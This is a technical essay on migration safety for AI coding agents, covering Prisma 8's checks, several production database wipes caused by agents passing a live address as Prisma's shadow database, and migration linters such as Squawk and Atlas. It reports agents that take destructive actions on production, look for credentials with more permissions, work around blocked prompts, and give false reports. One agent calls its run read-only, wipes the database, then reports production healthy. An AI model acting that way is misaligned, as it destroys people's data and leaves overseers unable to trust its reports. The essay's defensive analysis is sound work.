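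Developers can edit a Prisma migration in a TypeScript file, `migration.ts`, but the database runs `ops.json`, which Prisma compiles from that file. According to Prisma, the migration commands use a hash to detect hand edits to `ops.json` but never read `migration.ts`, so edits to the TypeScript file have no effect until someone recompiles it. A reviewer who reads only the TypeScript could approve a correction that the migration doesn't yet contain.

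A query also runs before and after every operation. For a new `phone` column, the first query checks that the column is missing and the second checks that it exists. Madden states that a failed check aborts the migration without modifying the database. This is plausible on PostgreSQL, apart from commands such as CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, but not on MySQL, which can't roll back schema statements.

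These checks confirm that an operation did what its author wrote. In Prisma's example of a data migration, the developer supplies one condition, which Prisma uses before the change to find out whether any rows need it and again afterwards to confirm that none are left. If an agent wrote the shop's cancellation this way and forgot the payment condition, the final check would find no old orders left to cancel and report success. A check of this kind would have helped the Replit user's agent, which assumed that its push had worked, but it would not help the shop.

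### Recognising the wrong database

Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records which version of the contract the database satisfies. Each migration specifies the version it starts from and won't run on a database with a different marker. Madden says this stops mistakes such as using the wrong `.env` file or connection string.

The marker check stops a migration run against the wrong database only if the two databases are at different versions. In a well-run project, staging and production have the same structure most of the time, because the team applies each migration to both. If an agent means to try a migration on staging but connects to production by mistake, the expected marker is there and the migration runs. The marker works well against drift and against migrations applied in the wrong order, but it is a poor way to tell production from a copy of it. `db update`, which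 doesn't use migration files, has no declared starting version to compare.

Rails, a web application framework for the Ruby language, identifies the database more directly. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a post on its developers' forum, describes a small table in which Rails records the environment, such as "production", in use when it last migrated the database. Before running tests, which may empty tables, Rails reads that name and stops if it is on a list of protected environments. This kind of check would suit the case of Bruno Lemos, whose test suite connected to his live database because a setting held the wrong address. The name is stored in the database itself, so a wrong address doesn't affect it.

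Some Rails developers objected to an extra table in every database, and the post's author proposed an alternative. A copy of production keeps the production name, so the check blocks tests on the copy until someone relabels it. The more serious weakness for agents is that the error Rails prints includes the environment variable that turns the check off.

### Evidence for Prisma's claims, and the problem of credentials

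Nearly everything known about how well Prisma's measures work comes from Prisma. Outsiders can inspect the published design and code, but the company has not published a trial in which agents attempted the same tasks with the old and new versions. Madden also writes that most data loss caused by agents comes from a few commands that change a database's structure, but again gives no count. Of the cases at Replit, PocketOS and Lemos's project, only the Replit case involved such a command.

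Forum threads by independent users of Drizzle and Cursor support the claim that agents can't answer interactive prompts and look for another route, but they don't show whether Prisma's replacement prevents losses. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment whose authors also make the database tool LibreDB Studio, wouldn't show this either. Its agent sends statements straight to the database from a process with no shell, which removes ways around the protections being tested. The agent therefore can't run Prisma or Drizzle, and never sees an error that names a flag. A test of the migration tools would need to give an agent a shell, a request for one new field, and a `.env` file that points at a decoy production database.

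Madden acknowledges that none of these measures restrains an agent that opens its own connection with production credentials, which he writes that developers often hand over, especially on small projects. Prisma 8 installs instructions that teach agents its own workflow, which is meant to make such direct access less likely. It can also reveal a direct change afterwards, because a structure altered outside Prisma no longer matches its marker, and the next `db verify` or migration reports the difference. This structural check would detect a dropped table but not one that an agent had emptied with DELETE or TRUNCATE, because emptying a table doesn't change its structure.

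Madden's proposed remedy is a service that holds the credentials itself. In July he announced a Migration Runner for databases hosted by Prisma. An agent would request a migration through a web interface, and the Runner would apply it to a duplicate of production, report any failure, and take a backup before running it on the real database. In September he was still describing what such a trial run "could" do. The agent would have an access token but not the database password, so it couldn't send its own SQL. It could still ask the Runner to perform a migration that drops a table, so a person would have to approve destructive requests somewhere the agent's token can't access. At PocketOS, too, the agent held only a token, which its owner had believed could only manage web domains.

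## Production databases wiped through Prisma's shadow database in 2026

In 2026, agents wiped at least two production databases with `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two database structures and prints the difference. Neither agent needed a force flag. Prisma may empty its disposable shadow database before comparing, and both agents had given the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

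### What the shadow database is for

A folder of migration files records a series of changes, but not the resulting database structure. To work out that structure from the text, a tool would have to interpret any SQL a developer might put in a file. Before version 8, Prisma instead ran all the files in the shadow database, on a real database server, and then read which tables existed there. According to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, `migrate dev`, the command that creates new migrations, detects drift this way, and `migrate diff` needs a shadow database whenever one side of the comparison is a folder of migration files.

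A helper in the support thread *Production Migrations after Dev Migrations* suggested such a comparison to a user whose database might no longer match its files. The command takes three values:

```text
prisma migrate diff
  --from-url             address of the target database
  --to-migrations        folder of migration files
  --shadow-database-url  address of a spare database
```

Prisma then

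1. drops everything in the shadow database;
2. runs every migration file there, oldest first;
3. reads the resulting structure from the shadow database;
4. reads the structure of the target;
5. prints the differences.

Prisma only reads the target database, but it erases whatever the shadow database holds. *schema engine*, a guide to the component that does this work, describes the step as "Erase all schema in the shadow database". Prisma does this because tables left over from an earlier run would make the migration files fail. Madden confirms that the erasure happens at the start of every run without a prompt, so Prisma's consent check for agents, built for commands such as `migrate reset`, offers no protection here.

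`migrate dev` usually creates a shadow database and deletes it afterwards, so developers don't have to choose one. This requires an account with permission to create databases. Some cloud hosts don't let customers create databases through SQL, and others limit each customer to one. Developers on these hosts have to set up the shadow database themselves and give Prisma its address. Neon no longer requires this, according to a reply in *Error P1001 while migrating with Prisma*, because its customers can now create databases through SQL.

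In Prisma 6 and earlier, users could pass the shadow database's address to `migrate diff` with the flag `--shadow-database-url`. Version 7 removed the flag, but an error message in Prisma's engine still mentioned it until April 2026, when *fix(schema-engine): remove reference to removed --shadow-database-url flag from error message* (happinessee, 2026) corrected the text. An agent that sees the flag in an error needs an address to use with it, and the project's `.env` file may contain only one.

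Prisma's documentation warns developers not to use the same address for the main database and the shadow database, because that "might delete all the data in your database".

### Wisp's read-only check

Wisp, which sells blogging software, discovered its data loss when a user logged in and received a brand-new account. The staff found no mass deletion in the application's logs and no suspicious recent release. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, describes how they worked out the cause from traces in the database.

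The users table held three rows, all created when people logged back in after the loss. The `_prisma_migrations` table, where Prisma records the migrations it has applied, was missing. A mass DELETE on the application's tables would not have affected it. PostgreSQL's count of deleted rows was also near zero for every table.

Wisp then looked at `reltuples`, PostgreSQL's stored estimate of how many rows each table has. The value was -1 for every important table, meaning that PostgreSQL had not yet collected statistics on it. Wisp calls this unambiguous evidence that the tables were new, but TRUNCATE also resets the value to -1 in current versions of PostgreSQL. The missing migrations table is better evidence, since neither TRUNCATE nor DELETE removes a table.

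A separate group of tables, maintained by an internal agent framework, had survived with months of data. Wisp concluded that only a Prisma command could have destroyed one group and spared the other. `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE` could have done the same, but it would not have created new, empty tables. The company's automated release process ran only `migrate deploy` and `migrate status`, and a successful `migrate deploy` would have left a filled migrations table.

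The remaining suspect was a command that somebody had run from a developer's machine. Claude Code saves each session as a file, and there were nearly 2,000 of them. Wisp searched these for destructive Prisma commands and found one matching session from the right time. Its agent had been working in a leftover copy of the project, where a `.env` file still held owner-level credentials from an earlier debugging job. The agent had run this:

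```text
npx prisma migrate diff \
  --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-url "$PROD" \
  --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

Just before the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy" and that it had made no changes.

The search that Wisp printed looks for `db push`, `migrate reset`, `migrate dev` and their force flags. The command that wiped the database, `migrate diff`, contains none of these, so the file must have matched because of something else in the session. Even people looking for a destructive Prisma command had not thought to include `migrate diff`. A blocklist built from the same search terms would have allowed it.

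The transcript shows the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and the first new user row dates from 14:33:51, 72 seconds later. Wisp writes that this match made a likely explanation certain. However, the row shows only that the database was empty by 14:33:51, so the wipe could also have happened during a quiet period earlier that day. The command is stronger evidence than the timing, because Prisma's documented behaviour is to empty whatever database it is given as the shadow.

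The agent gave a good report afterwards because Prisma had rebuilt the tables from the migration files, so production had exactly the structure those files described. Wisp doesn't reproduce the command's output, but it probably showed no differences. `migrate diff` compares structures and ignores rows, so an empty database passes if its tables are right. Counting the users before and after the command would have revealed the loss.

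Wisp's agent apparently meant to inspect the live database, since the address was in a variable named `PROD` and its final report was about production, although Wisp describes it as having simply inherited production credentials from its folder. The agent was wrong about what Prisma does with a shadow database. Bruno Lemos's agent emptied a live database that a setting had labelled as the test database. A reminder that the address belonged to production might have helped Lemos's agent, but Wisp's agent apparently already knew that and needed a warning that Prisma would erase the database at that address.

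Wisp, the only source for this incident, doesn't say when it happened and uses the story to advertise its publishing software. But it printed the full command, so anyone can test its effect on a throwaway database.

### Claude Opus 5 and a Supabase project

On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after Wisp's post, a developer lost a live database in the same way. The database was on Supabase, a PostgreSQL host, and the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer had given the agent access to production so that it could repair a personal project's schema on its own.

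Antipov (2026) describes the incident in more detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab. The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages and had allowed the agent to explore the code, run commands, and fix the structure and content. The agent wrote temporary scripts and ran Prisma commands. Then it passed the production database's address to `migrate diff` as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

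Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated migrations folder. The folder did not include two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, so those disappeared, while the others came back empty. The lost data included nearly 130 descriptions of software tools, settings for 21 comparison pages, user accounts and reviews. Outdated folders are common in projects that use `db push` instead of migrations, and they are a good reason to run `migrate diff`, which shows what the files lack.

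A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. Wisp's agent had reported success, and the company found out about the wipe from a customer. The accounts don't explain the difference, but the two missing tables may have caused errors in this agent's next queries, while at Wisp every table was still there.

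The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies. The only source for all of this is the developer's posts on Reddit. The AI Incident Database lists three reports, but two are articles about those posts, so they add little confirmation. One of the articles dates the loss to early August, which is impossible because Antipov described it on 30 July. On the same day, Madden cited what appears to be the same case as an argument for Prisma 8.

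### Railway customers and a database of 800,000 records

People also appear to have made the same mistake without an agent. In 2026, three customers of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS, asked for help on its support forum after passing a production database's address as the shadow database. None mentioned an agent, although an agent may have written the command.

Two of the three customers posted their commands, which used Prisma to compare the migration files with the schema file and gave the production address after `--shadow-database-url`. Both inputs are in the project folder, so the result doesn't depend on the production database. Prisma needed a database only to run the migration files in, and the customers gave it their existing production database.

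The state of the database afterwards depends on how far Prisma gets with the files. yousefnijim (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, found all 37 tables in place but empty on 17 July. The lost records included about 31 users and 22 businesses. All 44 migrations still showed as applied, whereas Wisp's migrations table had vanished. The post doesn't explain why the list of migrations was intact, but an intact list doesn't rule out a shadow database wipe.

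bushmasterhtps (2026), in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, lost about nine months of records in May. No application tables remained. When the team then ran `migrate deploy`, it failed on a migration that adds an index to the Task table, because that table didn't exist. The failed migration was the only one on record, so it was probably the first file in the folder, and no earlier file had created the table. If so, Prisma had emptied the database, started on the files, and stopped at the first one.

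azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, reported that a database with 66 applied migrations now had no tables at all. The post doesn't say whether the command ended in an error, so a failed replay is only one possible reason.

Railway told all three customers that it doesn't restore data lost through a user's own actions. A shadow database wipe, unlike the volume deletion at PocketOS, consists only of SQL statements from a customer with a valid password.

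In March 2026, Google's AI coding tool Antigravity ran a database push on a database of about 800,000 records, which caused its structure to drift from the migration files. Prisma suggested a reset, which the developer rejected because it would have erased the data. While he was trying another method, Prisma asked for a shadow database address, and he temporarily changed the connection address. Users soon told him that tables were missing, and his attempt to restore that morning's backup failed. The address change probably caused the loss through the shadow database, but this is unproven because his description leaves it unclear which address he changed.

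### What is particular to agents

The misunderstanding is easy to make because, as Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* points out, the word "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing. Using an existing database as the shadow database is also a natural mistake. About two years earlier, in the thread *Prisma shadow database*, a Railway customer had asked whether his existing PostgreSQL service could serve as the shadow database. Another user suggested a new service or a separate database on the same server, but added that he had never set up a shadow database.

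Agents may use `migrate diff` more often than people do. A person who wants to know how the database differs from the files can run `migrate dev` on a development machine. Agents usually have terminals that can't take input. According to Prisma's *Limitations and known issues*, `migrate dev` doesn't support these terminals, so an agent that runs it gets an error, and `migrate diff` is an obvious alternative. No published data shows how often agents use `migrate diff` for this reason.

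Agents also describe their commands to the people who supervise them. A developer at Wisp who had read only "no edits, no writes" would have had no reason to stop the session. Many agent tools ask for approval before risky commands and let harmless ones run freely, and a team could easily classify `migrate diff` as harmless because of its name. The person approving such a command needs to know which databases it connects to and what it does to each, which in this case means reading the structure of production and then erasing production.

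Wisp argues that a human engineer would feel the risk of working in a production environment and that an agent doesn't. The posts by Railway customers count against this, because people with live businesses at stake passed the same address to the same flag. There are too few known cases to compare error rates, and people who lose data to an agent probably get more attention than people who lose it through their own mistakes.

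One difference in the agents' favour is that Claude Code had recorded the exact command and when it ran, so Wisp could reconstruct an event that nobody had noticed. Wisp admits it was lucky that the record, a local file, survived.

### Planning without a shadow database

According to Prisma's *diff*, version 7 removed `--shadow-database-url` and the flags that took a target's address, so the commands that wiped these databases belong to version 6 or earlier. Version 7 still uses a shadow database and now reads its address from the project's configuration file. Putting a production address there would do the same damage, but a colleague could notice that it matches the main address beside it.

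Prisma 8 removes the shadow database because it compares two contract versions offline and doesn't need one. Neither people nor agents can then supply the wrong address for it, but Prisma also loses two checks that the shadow database made possible.

An offline plan can't reveal drift. Suppose the shop's staff add a `channel` column to the production orders table by hand during a busy week, to record whether an order came from the website or the phone. A month later, an agent adds `channel` to the contract and plans a migration:

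```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN channel text;
```

A reviewer would see nothing wrong with this. Under the old design, comparing the migration files with production would have shown the extra column before anyone wrote the migration. Prisma 8 can find the conflict only when someone runs a command that connects to production, such as `db verify`, or when the migration fails its first check. That failure is safe, but it happens at release time.

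Offline planning also doesn't show whether the SQL runs. Replaying the files in a shadow database would have shown bushmasterhtps's team that their first migration needed a table that no file created. It would also catch a typo in a hand-written statement, or a column type that needs an extension the server lacks. With Prisma 8, a team finds such errors only by running the migration somewhere, preferably on a development database first. Even when a shadow database replay succeeded, a missing trigger went unreported, because `migrate diff` doesn't show differences in views or triggers, according to Prisma's documentation.

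Prisma could have made the replay safer without removing it. A shadow database should contain only what migration files put there, so Prisma could have stopped when it found thousands of customer records. A simpler check, comparing the shadow database's address with the target's, would have stopped Wisp's command but not those of the Railway customers, whose commands had no target address to compare.

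### Keeping production credentials away from planning commands

Wisp chose to change what the agent's password allows. Its agents now connect through a PostgreSQL account that can read tables but not change them:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
```

If the agent passed this account's address as the shadow database, PostgreSQL would block it from dropping the tables and the command would fail. The account can still read production's structure, so the agent can check it for drift if it has a separate database to use as the shadow. The protection also covers `db push`, TRUNCATE and the shop's faulty UPDATE, and it doesn't depend on the Prisma version.

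The GRANT covers only tables that already exist, so the agent can't read tables from later migrations unless an administrator repeats the GRANT or changes the default permissions. An agent that gets a permission error may look for a password with more permissions, as the PocketOS agent looked for a token. Wisp keeps the owner's address in a file outside the project folder, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read that file. Storing the address on another machine would be safer.

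Wisp also recommends running each agent session in a separate copy of the project with its own read-only `.env` file. The session that wiped the database was already in a separate copy, so this works only if nobody puts the owner's password there. The company's written rules for Claude Code forbid using a live address as the shadow database. They also require permission before the agent runs certain commands. The list includes `prisma db reset` but not `prisma migrate reset`, which is Prisma's actual command. Like the instructions in the Replit user's project file, these rules work only if the agent follows them.

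Applying migrations still requires an account that can change production. That account can belong to the automated release process, as Wisp's did, because `migrate deploy` doesn't use a shadow database. Agents can then plan changes without being able to apply them to production.

For agents, the restricted account is the more urgent of the two remedies because it also stops mistakes unrelated to Prisma. It would not have helped the Railway customers if they typed the commands themselves with the owner's password, and offline planning protects people in that position better. Wisp's checklist also includes confirming the time of the last successful backup before a session starts. That would have limited the losses of all three customers, none of whom had a backup to restore.

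## Checking migration files for data loss and table locks: Squawk and strong_migrations

If agents only write migration files and a release process applies them, someone can check the files first. A migration linter automates part of that check. The simplest linters only read the file and don't connect to a database, so an agent can run them repeatedly without risk to production.

Squawk, an open-source linter of this kind for PostgreSQL, checks a file in three steps:

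1. It parses the SQL into a syntax tree, which records, for example, that a statement alters the table `orders` by dropping the column `paid`.
2. It runs each of its rules over the tree. A rule looks for one pattern, such as CREATE INDEX without the word CONCURRENTLY.
3. It prints every match with the line number, the rule's name, a reason and often a safer statement.

Strong Migrations does a similar job for Rails, where developers usually write schema changes in Ruby instead of SQL. It checks each operation while the migration runs on the developer's machine, and by default stops a dangerous one with an error. It can't analyze SQL that a migration passes as text, so it flags all such SQL. Strong Migrations' *Catch unsafe migrations in development* lists "executing SQL directly" among the checks.

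### One migration with four faults

Suppose the shop now records payment times in a `paid_at` column, and a developer asks an agent to tidy up the orders table. The agent writes this migration:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN paid;
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN placed_at TYPE date;
CREATE INDEX orders_status_idx ON orders (status);
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN customer_id SET NOT NULL;
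```

Changing `placed_at` to a date discards the time of day from all two million orders, and PostgreSQL makes the conversion without a warning. SET NOT NULL forbids orders without a customer number, which the table previously allowed. Squawk has a rule for each statement.

| Statement | Squawk rule | What the rule is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| DROP COLUMN | `ban-drop-column` | Breaking programs that still use the column |
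| TYPE date | `changing-column-type` | Breaking programs that depend on the type; blocking reads and writes while PostgreSQL rewrites the table |
| CREATE INDEX | `require-concurrent-index-creation` | Blocking writes while PostgreSQL builds the index |
| SET NOT NULL | `adding-not-nullable-field` | Blocking reads and writes while PostgreSQL scans the table |

Two of the statements destroy data, but none of the rules gives data loss as its reason. A developer who reads the warning about `placed_at` might check that the shop's code can handle dates and approve the change without thinking about the lost times. The linter documentation in *drop-column (US001)* explicitly warns of data loss and adds that restoring the column can't return the table to exactly how it looked before, even if all the values are recovered.

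Strong Migrations would stop at the DROP COLUMN with an error that includes "Active Record caches attributes, which causes problems when removing columns". Active Record is the part of Rails that handles database access. Running copies of the application keep the old list of columns in memory, so after the drop they may still try to write to `paid`, causing sales to fail until those copies restart.

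### Which statements lock the table

Every statement takes a lock on the tables it uses and holds it until its transaction ends. PostgreSQL has several lock modes, and two transactions can't hold conflicting modes on the same table at the same time. These are the ones that matter for the shop:

| Lock mode | Statements that take it | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS SHARE | SELECT | Only ACCESS EXCLUSIVE |
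| ROW EXCLUSIVE | INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE | CREATE INDEX and most ALTER TABLE statements |
| SHARE UPDATE EXCLUSIVE | CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, VALIDATE CONSTRAINT | Other schema changes, but not reads or writes |
| SHARE | CREATE INDEX | Writes |
| ACCESS EXCLUSIVE | DROP COLUMN, type changes, SET NOT NULL, TRUNCATE | Everything, including SELECT |

According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* page, the command takes an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock unless the page notes otherwise for a particular change. A statement that makes several changes takes the strictest lock any of them needs.

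How long the lock lasts depends on the work the statement does, not on the lock mode. DROP COLUMN takes milliseconds because PostgreSQL only hides the column. SET NOT NULL reads every row to check for null values. Most type changes rewrite the whole table. In boringSQL's *How not to change PostgreSQL column type*, changing a column from `integer` to `bigint` took 21.6 seconds on a table of seven million rows and about 600 megabytes. At that speed, rewriting the shop's two million orders would take about six seconds, during which no customer could open an order.

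The agent's file is worse than its statements would be separately, because many migration tools run each file in a single transaction. The lock from the DROP COLUMN would then last until the SET NOT NULL had finished, so customers couldn't read their orders even during the index build, which would allow reads on its own.

### How a waiting ALTER TABLE stops a site

Even a file that contained only the DROP COLUMN could take the shop offline. Samokhvalov (2021), in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, demonstrates the problem with three sessions and a table that has one row:

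1. The first session opens a transaction, reads the table and leaves the transaction open. It holds an ACCESS SHARE lock.
2. The second session runs SET NOT NULL, which needs ACCESS EXCLUSIVE and therefore waits.
3. The third session runs an ordinary SELECT, which hangs.

The SELECT waits because PostgreSQL queues lock requests, and the ALTER TABLE ahead of it has requested a lock that conflicts with every other lock. The SELECT doesn't conflict with the first session, which is also only reading. *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* (Farries, 2024) reproduces the same effect with an INSERT as well.

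Suppose the shop's website sends 20 queries a second to the orders table, and its PostgreSQL server accepts up to 100 connections, the default. At noon, the accountant starts a report that takes five minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The report starts reading the orders table. |
| 12:01:00 | The migration asks to drop `paid` and waits for the report. |
| 12:01:01 | Customers' queries begin to wait behind the migration. |
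| 12:01:05 | Waiting queries occupy all 100 connections, so pages that don't use the orders table fail too. |
| 12:05:00 | The report ends, and PostgreSQL drops the column in a few milliseconds. |
| 12:05:01 | The waiting queries run and the site recovers. |

The site was down for four minutes because of a change that needed only milliseconds of work. A rehearsal on a test database would have missed the delay because nobody was running a report there. Checking beforehand that nobody is reading the table doesn't help much either. Samokhvalov points out that a busy table may always have some short query in progress, so the check might never pass.

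Agents can also hold the lock that blocks a migration. Samokhvalov's first session changed nothing, but its open transaction still held up the others. An agent holds a lock in the same way when it runs an UPDATE in a transaction and keeps the transaction open while a person reviews the result. If a colleague's migration starts during the review, the whole site may have to wait until the review ends.

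The remedy is a short lock timeout, which the migration sets before it asks for the lock:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '50ms';
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN paid;
```

With a lock timeout of 50 milliseconds, a migration that can't get its lock in that time fails, and the queries waiting behind it continue. Farries reports that lock timeouts below two seconds are common. PostgreSQL doesn't retry, so the migration tool has to. Samokhvalov calculates that 1,000 attempts with no pause between them last only 50 seconds, and that reads which normally take 0.1 milliseconds would average nearly 50 milliseconds during that time. With a one-second pause, the same 1,000 attempts last about 17.5 minutes and block reads only about 5% of the time.

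In the shop example, the version without pauses would give up at 12:01:50, long before the report ended. The version with pauses would fail about 230 times and then succeed within about a second of 12:05. Samokhvalov recommends pauses that grow longer and vary randomly, so that a long wait takes fewer attempts. In his example run, the twelfth attempt succeeded.

`lock_timeout` limits only the waiting. Once the type change has its lock, it keeps it for the whole rewrite, however short the timeout.

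Squawk's `require-timeout-settings` rule warns about migrations that set no timeout. CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer that runs Squawk on migration files, hides these warnings as low-signal. That is reasonable if the migration tool sets the timeout itself, but a team that relies on CodeRabbit's comments needs to check that the migration tool does so.

### Safer versions of the four changes

*Common DB schema change mistakes* (2022) recommends releasing application code that no longer uses the column, waiting until every old copy of the application has stopped, and then dropping the column in a separate migration. That migration contains the same statement the agent wrote, so Squawk prints the same warning whether or not anyone has completed the earlier steps.

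**Changing the type.** The usual method adds a new column, copies the values across and then switches the application over:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN placed_on date;

-- repeat for each block of orders
UPDATE orders
SET placed_on = (placed_at AT TIME ZONE 'Europe/Berlin')::date
WHERE order_id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000;
```

Naming the time zone matters because PostgreSQL otherwise uses the session's. If that were UTC, an order placed in Berlin at half past midnight would move to the previous day. The rewrite in *Rule Reference*, another migration linter's documentation, fills the new column for the whole table in one UPDATE, then drops the old column and renames the new one to replace it. On the shop's live database, that UPDATE would lock all two million rows until it committed. The application also has to write to both columns during the changeover, or orders that arrive after the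 copy will have no date in the new one. The shop loses no data if it also keeps `placed_at`.

**Building the index.** CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY takes longer than an ordinary build. PostgreSQL can't run it inside a transaction, and Squawk has a separate rule that flags this. An agent that only adds CONCURRENTLY to its four-statement file will clear the first warning but trigger this one, so it needs to move the index to its own migration.

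If the build fails, it can leave behind an invalid index, which someone must drop before trying again. An agent may instead repeat the command with IF NOT EXISTS. PostgreSQL then finds an index with the same name, skips the build and reports no error, so the shop still has no working index.

**Requiring a customer number.** The safe version first adds a rule for new rows and then checks the old ones without blocking anybody:

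```sql
-- brief ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock, no scan
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT customer_present
    CHECK (customer_id IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;

-- scans the table while reads and writes continue
ALTER TABLE orders VALIDATE CONSTRAINT customer_present;

-- brief ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock; the scan is unnecessary
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN customer_id SET NOT NULL;
ALTER TABLE orders DROP CONSTRAINT customer_present;
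```

With NOT VALID, PostgreSQL adds the constraint without checking existing rows yet. This still takes the strictest lock, but SQLServerCentral describes the step as very quick because there is no scan. The constraint has to be validated in a separate transaction, since the first lock would otherwise last through the validation scan.

If some orders have no customer, VALIDATE CONSTRAINT fails, but the shop keeps running. GitLab's *NOT NULL constraints* describes spreading the change over several releases. Developers prevent new empty values, fill in the old ones, and check a clone of the production database for any that remain before continuing. An agent might clear the error by assigning the orders without customers to an arbitrary customer. Neither linter can check whether those values are correct.

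### Where the answer depends on the PostgreSQL version

Some of this advice holds only for certain versions of PostgreSQL, so Squawk accepts the version as an option, `--pg-version`.

Before PostgreSQL 11, adding a column with a default value rewrote the whole table. Since then, adding one with a constant default has been quick. Squawk's list of rules limits this warning to older versions, but *Add Column Check*, from another linter's documentation, still warns that PostgreSQL updates every row. On current versions, that warning is wrong for a constant such as `false`. A default that differs from row to row, such as a random identifier, still causes a rewrite, and Squawk's tests include such cases.

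The safe route to NOT NULL needs PostgreSQL 12 or later, according to eslint-plugin-postgresql's *no-set-not-null*. From that version, PostgreSQL skips the table scan if a validated CHECK constraint proves that the column has no NULLs. Going by the names of its test cases, Squawk reports SET NOT NULL on version 11 even after a validated check, and on version 12 if the check is missing, not validated or on another column.

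PostgreSQL 18 makes the CHECK constraint unnecessary. *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18* describes a change, committed by Álvaro Herrera in April 2025, that lets a developer add the NOT NULL constraint itself as NOT VALID and validate it later without an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock. An agent that learned the older method will write more statements than it needs, but they will still work.

Linters also disagree for reasons other than the version. *Rule Reference* treats a change from `integer` to `bigint` as critical. Banshee's *MG06 — ALTER COLUMN TYPE rewrites the table under a lock* lets the same change pass as a safe widening. The values are safe because every `integer` fits into a `bigint`, but the change took boringSQL 21.6 seconds. A developer who relied on Banshee would get no warning of the table rewrite and lock described in the rule's title.

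Squawk's suggestions can also be wrong. For a new UNIQUE constraint, its documentation shows two warnings with different remedies. One is to build the index concurrently and attach the constraint to it, which works. The other is to use NOT VALID, which PostgreSQL doesn't accept for UNIQUE constraints. An agent that tried the second remedy would get an error but lose no data.

### What the file leaves out

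A migration file doesn't contain the size of the table. According to the safe migrations guide for Ecto, a database library for Elixir, a change that locks a table with a million rows for milliseconds may lock one with more than 100 million for seconds. Squawk would print the same warnings if the orders table held only fifty test orders. A developer who sees many warnings about tiny tables may stop reading them closely.

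The migration file also doesn't show who still uses a column. An agent can search the application's code for `paid`, but it won't find the accountant's report if it's saved on her computer.

A linter also can't detect that a dropped column was meant to be renamed, as when the shop's developer wanted `placed_at` to become `ordered_at`. Squawk would warn about the drop, but it would also warn about the correct RENAME COLUMN, because a rename breaks programs that use the old name. An agent that compared the two versions by number of warnings would find no difference.

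Copying values into a new column is another blind spot. Supabase's *Slow Execution of ALTER TABLE on Large Table when changing column type* recommends adding a column, copying the values and dropping the old column. However, the UPDATE it prints runs the wrong way, and sets the old column from the new one:

```sql
UPDATE "table_name"
SET "old_column_name" = "new_column_name"::new_data_type;
```

The new column is still empty at that point, so the statement erases the old values, and the next step drops the column that held them. Anyone who followed the printed instructions would lose all the values unless a NOT NULL constraint made the UPDATE fail. A linter would warn about the DROP COLUMN, but it would give the same warning if the copy were correct. An agent dealing with a slow type change may well find this page. Comparing the two columns before the drop would reveal the mistake.

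The shop's faulty cancellation of 1,900,000 orders would also pass, since it is a valid UPDATE with a WHERE clause. Squawk has a rule against TRUNCATE ... CASCADE, the statement that emptied Bruno Lemos's database, but the rule wouldn't have helped him because the statement came from a test cleanup rather than a migration file.

### Simulating the migration with Atlas

Atlas, whose dry run compares the current structure with the desired one, also has a linter, `atlas migrate lint`. The linter runs the migration in a scratch database and compares the structure before and after. The statement that changes `placed_at` to a date doesn't include the old type, but Atlas can read it from the scratch database.

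For a dropped column, Atlas reports separately that the change is destructive and that programs using the column will fail, which is clearer than a warning about broken programs alone. Atlas' *Safe DDL on Large Warehouse Tables* shows a suggested fix, which is to check that the column is empty before the migration. Every order has a value in `paid`, so this check would stop the shop's migration, and the developer would have to decide whether those values were redundant.

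Atlas' *Safe NOT NULL Migrations on PostgreSQL* also distinguishes two risks of `SET NOT NULL`. Existing NULL values would abort the migration, and PostgreSQL would hold a lock while scanning the table. With the `check` and `lock_safe` settings, Atlas handles these risks when it plans the change, so the developer doesn't have to remember the four-statement version.

The scratch database contains structure but no orders, so Atlas can't measure how long a rewrite would take. *Safe DDL on Large Warehouse Tables* explains that the linter reports whether a change destroys data or breaks compatibility, but not how much data it rewrites. To learn how long the rewrite takes, a team has to time the migration on a copy of the real data. Atlas also needs the scratch database's address, as Prisma did for its shadow database, and a team should make sure that the address doesn't point to production.

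### Evidence, and agents that silence the linter

The published evidence for these linters is mostly demonstrations and engineers' experience. Anyone can reproduce the lock queue in a few minutes with three sessions, but how often it stops real sites is less clear. Samokhvalov writes that he has seen dozens of projects where experienced engineers, himself included, made this mistake, but he doesn't name or date an outage. Squawk's documentation gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms.

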